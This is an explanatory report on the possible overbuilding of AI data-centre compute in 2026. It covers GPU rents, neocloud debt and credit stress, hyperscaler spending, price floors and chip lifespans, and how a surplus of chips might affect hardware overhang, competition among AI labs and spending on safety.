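# Speculative overbuilding of AI compute: effects on AI capability, competition and safety spending

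## What an overbuild is and what "overhang" means

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. An overbuild occurs when companies have installed more compute than they can rent out at a price that covers its full cost, including the cost of building it. AI companies, cloud providers and their lenders are now paying for data centres before demand is proven. If demand falls short, the chips will still be there. This matters for AI safety because cheap chips could help developers build more capable models sooner, and developers short of money could cut the staff, compute and time that go into making models safe.

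### What the chips do

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Producing an answer takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions on these parameters, and most of these operations can run at the same time. AI chips perform thousands of them at once. The most common AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium serve the same purpose. Customers usually rent chips by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour.

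Training sets the parameters. For weeks or months, thousands of linked chips run the model on huge quantities of text and other data, compare its predictions with the data, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model for users. Research experiments get less public attention but take most of the research budget. They include small trial runs, tests of new methods, the production of artificial training data, and models that nobody outside the company ever sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. At two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 percent. These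 figures are shares of spending and have wide margins of error. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of the actual arithmetic is probably somewhat higher.

All of this work draws on the same chips. In March 2025, a new image generator from OpenAI became so popular that the company ran short of compute. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that it took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports that he called this "sacrificing the future for the present". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) says that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built software that assigns its workloads to different makes of chip at different cloud companies. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, because a very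 large training run needs many of them wired closely together, while older or scattered ones can still serve users.

Economists have turned this rivalry into a simple constraint. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides a lab's compute into a share i for customers, a share x for capability research (training included) and a share s for safety research, with

i + x + s = 1.

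*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same equation and concludes that compute moved into research comes out of customer services or safety. However, the constraint applies to shares of compute, so a lab that doubles its total can double the amount it devotes to each of the three. A fall in the price of compute therefore does not by itself determine what happens to safety work.

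AI compute also has customers besides the best-known labs. The research organisation Epoch AI tentatively estimated that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists likely uses of the rest, including work by smaller developers, freely downloadable models, video and audio generation, biology, robotics, and the recommender systems that pick posts and advertisements.

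### Rent, cost and share prices

Whether an overbuild exists depends on how the rent for a GPU-hour compares with the full cost of supplying one. A chip might cost $35,000 installed, including its share of the building and power supply (these are illustrative round figures). If it is rented 80 percent of the time for five years, it supplies about 35,000 GPU-hours, so the owner has to recover $1.00 on each. Electricity, cooling and staff might add $0.40, bringing the full cost to $1.40 per GPU-hour before interest.

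At a rent of $2.00 the owner makes money. At $0.90 the owner will never earn back the purchase price, and the chip is part of an overbuild. Renting it out still makes sense, because the $35,000 is already spent and each rented hour brings in $0.50 more than the chip costs to run. Switching the chip off makes sense only if the rent falls below $0.40. An overbuild can also arise without a fall in rent. If customers rent the chip only 40 percent of the time, the full cost per rented hour rises to about $2.40, which is more than the $2.00 rent. Surplus compute therefore means both chips that sit idle because of an overbuild and chips that rent for less than their full cost.

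Idle chips alone are weak evidence of an overbuild, because they may be waiting to be installed in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes.

The definition of an overbuild does not depend on share prices. Shares of AI companies could halve while every chip stays rented at a good price, because investors had hoped for more. A credit squeeze is also different from an overbuild. If lenders withdrew, neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out, would have to stop building, which could mean fewer chips and higher rents. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can fund much of their building from other profits,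 so they could create a surplus while credit stayed easy and their shares held up. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that rents had risen by about 30 percent that year, a sign that chips were scarce.

Long contracts determine who bears the loss. Forlini reports that Anthropic has agreements for future compute lasting between one and 20 years. If rents collapsed, a lab bound to a fixed price would keep paying it, so the lab would bear the loss instead of the chips' owner. Rivals renting at the new price would benefit from the surplus.

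### Three kinds of overhang

Writers on AI risk use the word "overhang" for several kinds of unused potential, and an overbuild affects each differently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about hardware overhang in *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how suddenly advanced AI might take off. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers have the software. The first such system would then soon be followed by many more. If the software came first, while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would start out rare. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* roughly estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train and about eight to run. On those figures, the chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies at once. By the same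 reader's rule of thumb, tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine and to run it by three, so the chips that trained a model three times as large could run 3,750 copies. An overbuild would add to the hardware available to run copies.

Software can produce much the same situation. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes an overhang triggered by a new algorithm that uses existing machines far more efficiently than earlier algorithms did.

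In a post for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman uses "compute overhang" to mean the extent to which leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities, especially by using more training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. It can be measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a lab's largest training run so far took 10^26 arithmetic operations and it could soon carry out one of 10^28, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. It is less clear how much capability the extra compute would add. After a slowdown, labs might jump to where they would have been had they scaled up steadily, or they might only resume their old rate of progress. Stein-Perlman thinks the result would be somewhere in between, partly because a lab learns from each intermediate run and cannot simply skip it. He mentions that cheaper compute could also let labs scale up quickly, but sets that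 case aside because his post is about labs that slow down and restart.

An overbuild would create the set-aside case, but the effect is modest on a logarithmic scale. With a fixed budget, halving the rent adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute, and adding a full order requires a 90 percent fall. Gan cites a finding that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so halving rents would add roughly as much as half a year of growth at that rate. A lab whose own budget halved at the same time would gain nothing. Labs also have some compute overhang without any glut. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI could in principle have spent about ten times as much on final training runs in 2024 if it had given up the experiments it used to decide what to train.

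A capability overhang consists of abilities that existing models or hardware could provide but that nobody has yet drawn out or put to use. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical customers use them. It reports that among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, a heavy user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem, as the median user. Token counts measure depth of use but only loosely measure value, and these come from a company that sells the use. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of such a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product has no clear market fit. Cheap GPU-hours would help close the gap where cost keeps people from longer reasoning, but they would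 do little for someone who has never thought of a task to give the model.

### Why an overbuild is unlike a pause

Overhang mostly comes up in arguments about pausing AI development. Bostrom (2026), for example, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a government that bans progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and capabilities shoot back up towards the old trend, leaving safety researchers and the public little time to adjust.

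In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, and a lab normally gives half of its compute to capability research. A lab that starts a year late has four times the total compute, so it can reach the same milestones on the original path with one eighth of its chips. If it used more, it could catch up.

In a pause, a rule restricts how chips can be used. They may sit unused or do only permitted work, and one of the proposals that Gan examines would have every chip serving customers. No lab may start a forbidden training run, however far the rent for chips drops. An overbuild involves no such rule, so the rent falls until somebody finds the chips worth using, or until it no longer covers electricity and upkeep and the owners switch them off. Compute therefore becomes available piecemeal, as contracts run out and owners fail, and goes to whoever has cash at the time, so there is no single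 day when every lab can resume training.

The supply of new chips also differs. Gan's late starter benefits because compute keeps growing on schedule during the wait. AI Impacts doubts that compute would keep growing on schedule even in a pause, since AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs. There is more reason for doubt in an overbuild, because a glut makes customers stop ordering chips. An overbuild therefore provides a large stock of compute now but, quite possibly, slower growth later.

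There are few precedents for a pause leading to faster progress afterward. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found one case where growth sped up after an outside interruption. This was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963, then rose sharply for two years once private car builders could get jet engines, which had been developed for military aircraft during the war. In that respect, the case resembles an overbuild as much as a pause, because people with small budgets gained access to an expensive input that others had paid to develop.

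### From surplus chips to safety spending

An overbuild could affect safety spending in five steps. Excess capacity lowers the price of renting compute. Lower rents and sales by owners in financial trouble bring in new users and owners. Some of them train more capable models or get more out of existing ones. These gains change the competition among developers by strengthening some and perhaps adding others. Developers then change what they spend on safety. The most worrying case is a race, in which each developer gains by being first and may cut safety spending to get there.

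Each of these links can fail. Rents may not fall if demand catches up within a year or owners keep spare chips off the market. The new users may want the chips for advertising or video, which would change frontier AI little. Even if frontier developers get more compute, it may not help them much. In Gan's scenario, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute behind it, so doubling the chips raises speed by about 41 percent. A bust that removes several labs might ease competition rather than intensify it. Lower rents also make safety research cheaper, because it runs on the same chips.

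Safety spending can also fall without any of these steps. A lab that loses access to credit may have to cut spending to pay its debts, and it could lay off safety staff even if there is no surplus of chips and compute is as expensive as ever.

If each of the five links had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about one time in six. The links are unlikely to be independent, because the shortage of money that leads owners to sell their chips also limits who can afford to buy them.

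## Spending, debt and chip rents in late 2026

Data centre builders have to order chips, power and buildings long before they know how much compute customers will want. They made many of their current commitments while chips were scarce. By December 2026, some of their lenders had pulled back, and rents for some chips had started to fall.

### Why sensible firms build too much

Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before finding out how many people want one. Suppose a firm forgoes a profit of c on each GPU-hour of demand that it has to turn away, and loses e on each GPU-hour that it cannot sell. It does best by building up to the capacity Q at which

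P(demand ≤ Q) = c / (c + e).

If a chip costs $1.00 per GPU-hour to buy and $0.40 to run, and customers pay $3.40 during a shortage, an idle chip loses its owner $1.00 an hour, while being one chip short means forgoing $2.00 an hour in profit. Dividing that $2.00 by the $3.00 sum of the two losses gives two thirds, so the firm should build enough to have spare capacity in two cases out of three. If a customer who is turned away also takes future business worth another $2.00 elsewhere, the fraction rises to four fifths, so a firm can decide well and still have spare chips most of the time.

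This matters mainly because firms tend to have spare capacity at the same time, since they all depend on demand for AI. If they had bad luck at different times, one firm's spare chips could serve another's customers. The calculation also treats the $3.40 rent as fixed. One firm may be too small to change the rent, but when all of them build on the same forecast, the rent falls for everyone.

Long construction times delay the correction, because rents stay high while the new sites are unfinished, and high rents encourage more orders. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on the Financial Times, the New York Times and Axios, gives two examples. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has contracts for $430 billion of future revenue but has not completed any data centres. Nscale, a British neocloud, had about 25,000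 advanced chips online in August 2026 and planned for nearly 500,000.

Many of these projects depend on a few customers. OpenAI accounts for most of SB Energy's contracted revenue and is also a major customer of CoreWeave. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of Nscale's contracts. If one of these customers scales back its plans, several builders lose expected business at once.

Customers also have reason to reserve more compute than they expect to use, since a lab can try to sublet any excess but must turn users away or halt research if it runs short. Builders then show lenders the resulting contracts as proof of demand. Chip makers may also be working from inflated figures. *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said chip makers projected more chips than his company expected to use.

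Suppliers add to the building by financing their own customers. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found from the company's filings that CoreWeave owed $6.9 billion under such arrangements at the end of September 2026, up from $4.2 billion three months earlier. Nvidia also bought $2.0 billion of the $3.0 billion in shares that CoreWeave sold privately in the first nine months of the year. Suppliers can profit from such financing even when customers don't repay in full. If a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $10,000 to make (again, illustrative figures), a supplier that sells it on credit makes money even if the buyer pays only half. But such sales make demand look stronger than it would be if every buyer had to find an outside lender.

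The builders' obligations often outlast their income. The New York Times reported that CoreWeave signs data-centre leases of 15 years or more but rents the capacity out for shorter terms. Some investors therefore compare it with WeWork, the office-rental company that took long leases and sublet the space for short periods. CoreWeave rejects the comparison. The mismatch can help the company while chips are scarce, since it can raise the rent at each renewal, but in a surplus it has to renew at lower rents while its own lease payments continue.

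### The scale of the spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion, about 80 percent more than in 2025. Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6 percent of American economic output, compared with peaks of 2.2 percent for the railways and 1.1 percent for the internet and telecommunications.

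By late October, the same four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. The build-out has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in. Profits from their other businesses are therefore less able to absorb losses than before.

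Debt finances a growing share of AI infrastructure spending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half funded from outside the companies, mostly through debt. A year later, the Bank expected hyperscalers to more than double their AI-related bond sales in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

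The Bank also estimated hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that this includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, so it covers more than Bloomberg's count of future spending. It also covers one more company, SpaceX. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the figure is not an estimate of losses. Losses would reach that total only if every asset behind it became worthless.

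The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips, is an example of circular financing. Another is SB Energy, whose backers include Nvidia and OpenAI and whose main customer is OpenAI. A setback at OpenAI would reduce SB Energy's revenue and weaken one of its backers. The committee added that the effects of recent market swings had been limited so far and that the British financial system had been resilient.

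### Lenders pull back

Borrowing for AI weakened before chip rents did. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June 2026 and only $23 billion in September. Monthly totals are noisy because a few very large deals can double them, but on 7 October investors worldwide also sold off AI-related shares and bonds over worries about the economy and AI spending.

CoreWeave suffered most visibly. One of its bonds, which pays 9.75 percent interest and is due in 2031, fell to about 79 cents on the dollar in the week of 20 October, according to Burns (2026) in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. A buyer at that price would earn about 16 percent a year if CoreWeave paid in full. The cost of insuring the company's debt against default also jumped.

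The New York Times reported that bond investors saw a better than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. Analysts can derive such odds from s, the extra yearly return that investors demand over a safe bond, and R, the share of their money they expect to recover after a default. The implied yearly chance of default, h, is roughly

h = s / (1 − R).

If the credit spread s is 11 percent and the recovery rate R is 40 percent, then the yearly default rate h is about 18 percent, and the chance of default within five years is 1 − e^(−5h), or about 60 percent. The true chance is probably lower, because part of the spread pays investors for bearing the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called the market's moves irrational.

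Both sides can cite CoreWeave's finances. *CoreWeave investor explains...* (Edwards, 2026) lists $35.6 billion of debt and $16.3 billion of lease liabilities in the second quarter of 2026, when the company lost $1.4 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. But it also had $103.7 billion of contracted future revenue, 41 percent of it due by the end of 2028. Evan Schlossman, whose fund bought a stake in CoreWeave, told Edwards that the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning customers must pay whether or not they use the chips.

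Take-or-pay contracts protect CoreWeave from a fall in rents while they last, if the customers can pay. Schlossman's argument is strongest for Microsoft, which has large profits from other businesses, and weaker for OpenAI, which does not. Late construction can also weaken such contracts. Anthropic can cancel its $45 billion deal with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia is delayed. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, has given the developer of a New Mexico site a force majeure notice over fears that the site will not open on time in 2028. In such a notice, a company claims that events beyond its control may excuse it from a contract.

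CoreWeave's secured loans still traded at about 98 to 99 cents on the dollar on 22 October, so their lenders evidently expected the customers to keep paying. These loans have first claim on particular chips and contracts, and each is repaid from its own deal's account before the parent company receives anything. The heavy losses fell on the unsecured bonds, whose holders have no such claim.

A fall in rents could still cost the parent company money through these loans. Cape Fear Advisors found that under one of them, the repayment schedule stays the same even if CoreWeave and a customer agree on a lower price, unless the lenders consent to a change. The parent would then have to cover the shortfall. Its principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during the third quarter.

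CoreWeave responded to the higher yields by changing how it raises money. It told investors on 10 November that, at current yields, it did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027. It expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. This money helps CoreWeave keep building but makes new projects depend more on customers with cash. Under its newest loan facility, lenders cover at most 70 percent of capital spending, so a $10 billion project needs at least $3 billion from elsewhere.

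Other neoclouds had trouble selling shares. Shares in the South Korean company Elice fell more than 32 percent on their first day of trading, and the Australian company Firmus shelved its listing within three days of starting to market it. SB Energy also put its listing on hold. The chief executive of Nebius, another neocloud, said the company had raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion that its planned data centres need. The research company Gartner expects 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030.

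Some funding is still available despite the squeeze. In September, CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, at an interest rate of only 2.875 percent. Nebius raised $5.75 billion in August. Both sales came before the October sell-off, so they are weaker evidence of what a neocloud could raise in December. A Morningstar analyst told Burns that selling shares or convertible notes was now the natural choice for CoreWeave.

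Projects also face obstacles besides financing. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large American data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Utility regulators have refused grid connections to projects that do not bring their own power. Microsoft dropped out as the main customer of Nscale's first British site, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of the American data-centre pipeline credible. Every cancelled project reduces the compute that will be available in a few years, so the squeeze makes a later overbuild less likely even as it raises the risk of bankruptcies now.

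### Chip rents in November and December

On 24 November the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had found rents still rising weeks earlier, told its clients that it saw signs of a broader cooldown in prices for Nvidia's chips. Its main example was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google.

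*AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent, from between $15 and $15.50 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. The new price is about what Anthropic and Google already pay for much larger orders, so small customers no longer face the premium they had been paying because they could not find chips elsewhere.

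SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. SpaceX is offering them at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23 percent below the market rate at the time of the offer. Since the chips will not be available until early 2027, the low price suggests that SpaceX expects rents for older chips to keep falling.

Anthropic's reason is unknown. Taiwan's Liberty Times, in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金* (2026), reported on 27 November that neither company had publicly confirmed the price cuts or the non-renewal. Anthropic may need less compute, or it may be replacing old chips with newer ones that do more work for the same electricity. The batch is large, but the agreement with SpaceX that Anthropic announced in May covered more than 220,000 chips. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the non-cancellable terms of some of its SpaceX contracts end in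 January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's decisions then will be better evidence about its needs than the non-renewal of one batch of older chips.

Ornn, which compiles an index from actual rental deals, recorded a wider decline. The Chinese news service Cailianshe published Ornn's figures in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (2026). The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips, and the peaks below are calculated from the reported falls.

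| Chip | Peak rent, autumn 2026 | Rent around 24 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

In the week to 28 November, the B200's rent rose by 4.7 percent to $9.52, while the B300's fell by another 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes, in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the H200 and the older H100 also rose that week. If these figures are comparable with Ornn's, the B200's rent had already regained about half of what it had lost.

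On 28 November, Musk wrote that groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, that some tightly connected clusters were getting much more expensive, and that SpaceX's average rent per chip was rising. His first claim supports SemiAnalysis's report of cheaper small deployments. Musk has an interest in high rents because SpaceX rents out chips, but his other two claims are plausible, since very large training runs need tightly connected chips. On his account, a startup serving users could find cheap chips, while a frontier lab planning a large training run could not.

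The Information has also reported on unwanted hardware. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they did not need. One would expect this from customers who had reserved extra capacity during a shortage. Brokers see many of these offers, but their impressions are not a count of spare chips.

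Servers can go unsold even when users want as much compute as before, because neoclouds may be unable to borrow the money to buy them or may lack powered buildings to put them in. New American rules may also have moved some of the supply. They stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expects this to send more chips to the United States.

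### A glut, a price correction or a credit problem

Reported rents are far above the level an overbuild would produce. SpaceX is asking $5 per GPU-hour for its H200s. At that rent, the illustrative $35,000 chip described earlier, which has a full cost of about $1.40 per GPU-hour, would earn back its purchase price in about 13 months. A $5 rent would cover the full cost even if it were three times as high. An owner who bought chips when prices were highest and needs high rents to last for years is in a riskier position.

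Rents have also fallen from an unusually high level. Epoch AI found that they had already risen about 30 percent by May 2026, and Parekh's November newsletter reports that B200 rents were up 48 percent since late August, so the autumn fall of 8.8 percent reversed only a small part of the gain. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Newman (2026) described compute as scarce in May, although the world's supply had grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. At that time xAI could not use its own Colossus 1 data centre, and Anthropic immediately took it over as a tenant.

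EconoTimes, in *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), reports that customers bought 79 percent more tokens in November than in October. The average price fell by 39 percent, so total spending grew by only 8 percent, down from 40 percent the month before. Growth of 8 percent a month would still multiply spending two and a half times in a year, but one month is too short to establish a trend. The slowdown matters for rents because the labs have to pay for their chips with this spending or with money from investors.

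Late 2026 is best described as a serious credit problem at the neoclouds together with a price correction for small groups of chips and some newer models. The credit problem is better documented. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell into distress in October, before B200 and H200 rents peaked, so a collapse in chip rents cannot have been the main cause. Share prices followed the rental news more closely. On 24 November, the day of the SemiAnalysis report, CoreWeave and Nebius shares each fell 11 percent and Nvidia shares fell nearly 6 percent. Those falls reflect investors' fears about future rents and are not evidence that chips already stand idle.

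The case for a real surplus in 2027 is stronger. In June the bank JPMorgan estimated that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, after 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. Many of the new chips will be more capable than those already installed, so computing power should grow faster than shipments. If builders can find the money and electricity to install them, and spending on AI grows no faster than its slow November pace, rents could fall much further. If builders can't install them, many of the new chips may sit in warehouses while the chips already running continue to earn good rents.

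## How cheap surplus chips can get and how long they last

If chip rents keep falling in 2027, how low they can go depends mainly on the cost of running a chip. An owner who has already paid for a chip does better renting it out at any price above that cost than leaving it idle.

### The floor and the full cost

Let P be the cost of an installed chip, Y the number of years it earns money, u the share of hours that customers rent it, and c the cost of running it for an hour. The owner recovers the full cost if the rent per GPU-hour is at least

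(P / (8,760 × Y) + c) / u,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Once the chip is in place, the owner can ignore the term with P, which leaves a floor of c / u.

Three economists at the Bank of Italy supply usable inputs. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation, costs about $3.0 million. Land, building, electrical equipment, cooling and other items add $1.5 million, for a total of $62,500 per chip. Running the rack costs about $190,000 a year, or $0.30 per chip-hour, of which electricity accounts for $0.17. If customers rent the chips 80 percent of the time for five years, the formula gives these results:

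| What the rent has to cover | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Full cost, plus a 10 percent yearly return on the money | $2.73 |
| Full cost, before interest | $2.16 |
| All running costs | $0.38 |
| Electricity for the rented hours only | $0.17 |

The price floor is a range because it depends on how much the owner saves by switching chips off. Leaving a chip unrented for an afternoon saves only electricity, while closing the rack for a year also saves most of the maintenance, networking and staff costs.

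The B200, a similar chip, rented for $9.52 in late November. That rent would have to fall by about 77 percent to reach the full cost before interest, and by 96 percent to reach the running cost. An owner who had paid twice as much per chip would still break even at $3.94.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) does a similar calculation for a cheaper chip, which costs 120,000 yuan and runs constantly for three years. It estimates a full cost of $0.78 an hour, of which power and maintenance make up $0.14. In both examples the running cost is less than a fifth of the full cost, so a severe glut could push rents more than 80 percent below what builders need to break even.

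After a bankruptcy, a new owner can profit from the same chips at a rent too low to cover the first owner's costs. Suppose the first owner fails after two years and a buyer takes over the chips, with their share of the site, for $12,500 each. With three years of use left, the buyer's full cost is about $0.97 per GPU-hour, so it makes a profit at a rent of $1.50.

The sale does not lower the floor on rents, however, because the first owner would also have accepted any rent above the running cost. Low rents mostly cause low resale prices, not the reverse. At an expected rent of $1.50, each chip would earn about $23,600 after running costs over its remaining three years, so competing buyers should bid well above $12,500. A price that low would mean buyers were short of cash or expected rents to fall further.

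### What holds rents above the floor

Chips differ in how much electricity they need for the same work. As rents fall, owners switch off the least efficient ones first, and the supply shrinks. The rent should then settle near the running cost of the least efficient chips that customers still need, which leaves owners of more efficient chips with a margin over their own running costs.

Fixed-term contracts protect chip owners' income more than they protect the market price. *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers rent B200s at spot prices, for immediate use, and on one-year or two-year terms. Spot rents could therefore collapse while many owners kept collecting the old rent. Contracts can even push spot rents below the floor. A customer that must pay for chips and their electricity whether or not it uses them gains by subletting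 idle ones at any price above zero, if the contract allows it.

Scarce power keeps some chips in warehouses and makes the others more expensive to run. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) modelled gas plants built at data centres in south-eastern Colorado and estimated that their electricity would cost about $0.14 per kilowatt-hour at a site with 500,000 chips and $0.21 at one with 24,000. At those prices, a chip that draws 1.3 kilowatts including cooling (an illustrative figure) would cost $0.19 to $0.27 an hour to power, compared with $0.10 at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. But part of the higher price pays for building the gas plant. Once the plant is built, that money is also spent, and the price floor is closer to the cost of the fuel.

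Builders pay extra for early power because waiting costs them more. In one of the study's cases, raising the assumed value of an idle chip from $1 to $4 an hour increased the effective cost of power from about $0.62 to $1.85 per kilowatt-hour. A glut would lower the value of an idle chip, so builders would have less reason to pay extra.

Lenders that take over chips after a default may sell them slowly, because selling thousands at once would lower the price of the rest. Waiting is expensive too. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, fitted a curve to eBay prices for the A100, an Nvidia chip released in 2020 at about $12,000:

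P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β),

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, τ is 61.7 months and β is 4.66. Because β is greater than 1, the rate of loss increases with age. On this curve an A100 was worth about $8,800 after four years and $5,000 after five, so a lender that waited out the fifth year would have lost 43 percent. The listings begin only three to four years after release, which makes the curve a poor guide to younger chips. A lender can also collect rent while it waits for a buyer, so keeping chips off the resale market need not keep them off the rental market.

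### How long a chip stays useful

Many GPUs in supercomputers have lasted well beyond three years. In the best-cooled part of Titan, an American machine that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95 percent of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from just over 60 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on position. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French public supercomputer Jean Zay uses its chips heavily for five to six years and then moves them to lighter duty for several more. The common claim that AI chips wear out within three years has weaker support. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to an anonymous Google engineer whose remarks an anonymous investor had posted online.

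Newer chips run hotter and may fail more often. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found a yearly failure rate of 9 percent. At that rate, with no repairs or replacements, 62 percent of the chips would still work after five years, and half after a little over seven. Repairs would make the stock last longer. Cao and colleagues ran 128 second-hand V100s, a chip they date to 2018, for a year and recorded 58 incidents. Restarts and resets fixed 50 of them, and only one of the eight replaced parts was a GPU. They had tested the chips beforehand and discarded the bad ones, so a buyer of untested chips should expect more failures.

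Accounting lives are weaker evidence, because firms choose them partly by judgment and can change them. Hyperscalers write their chips off over about five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2025 Amazon cut the life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five. It had also taken a charge of about $920 million for retiring some equipment early. Its explanation, quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, was the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. That same month Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

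National Law Review reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks the chips' real economic life is two to three years, while Nvidia defends four to six. Which figure is right matters a great deal for whether an overbuild exists. If the life is three years instead of five, the cost of the GB200 rack alone rises from $1.19 to $1.98 per rented hour. The price floor does not change, because it excludes the purchase price.

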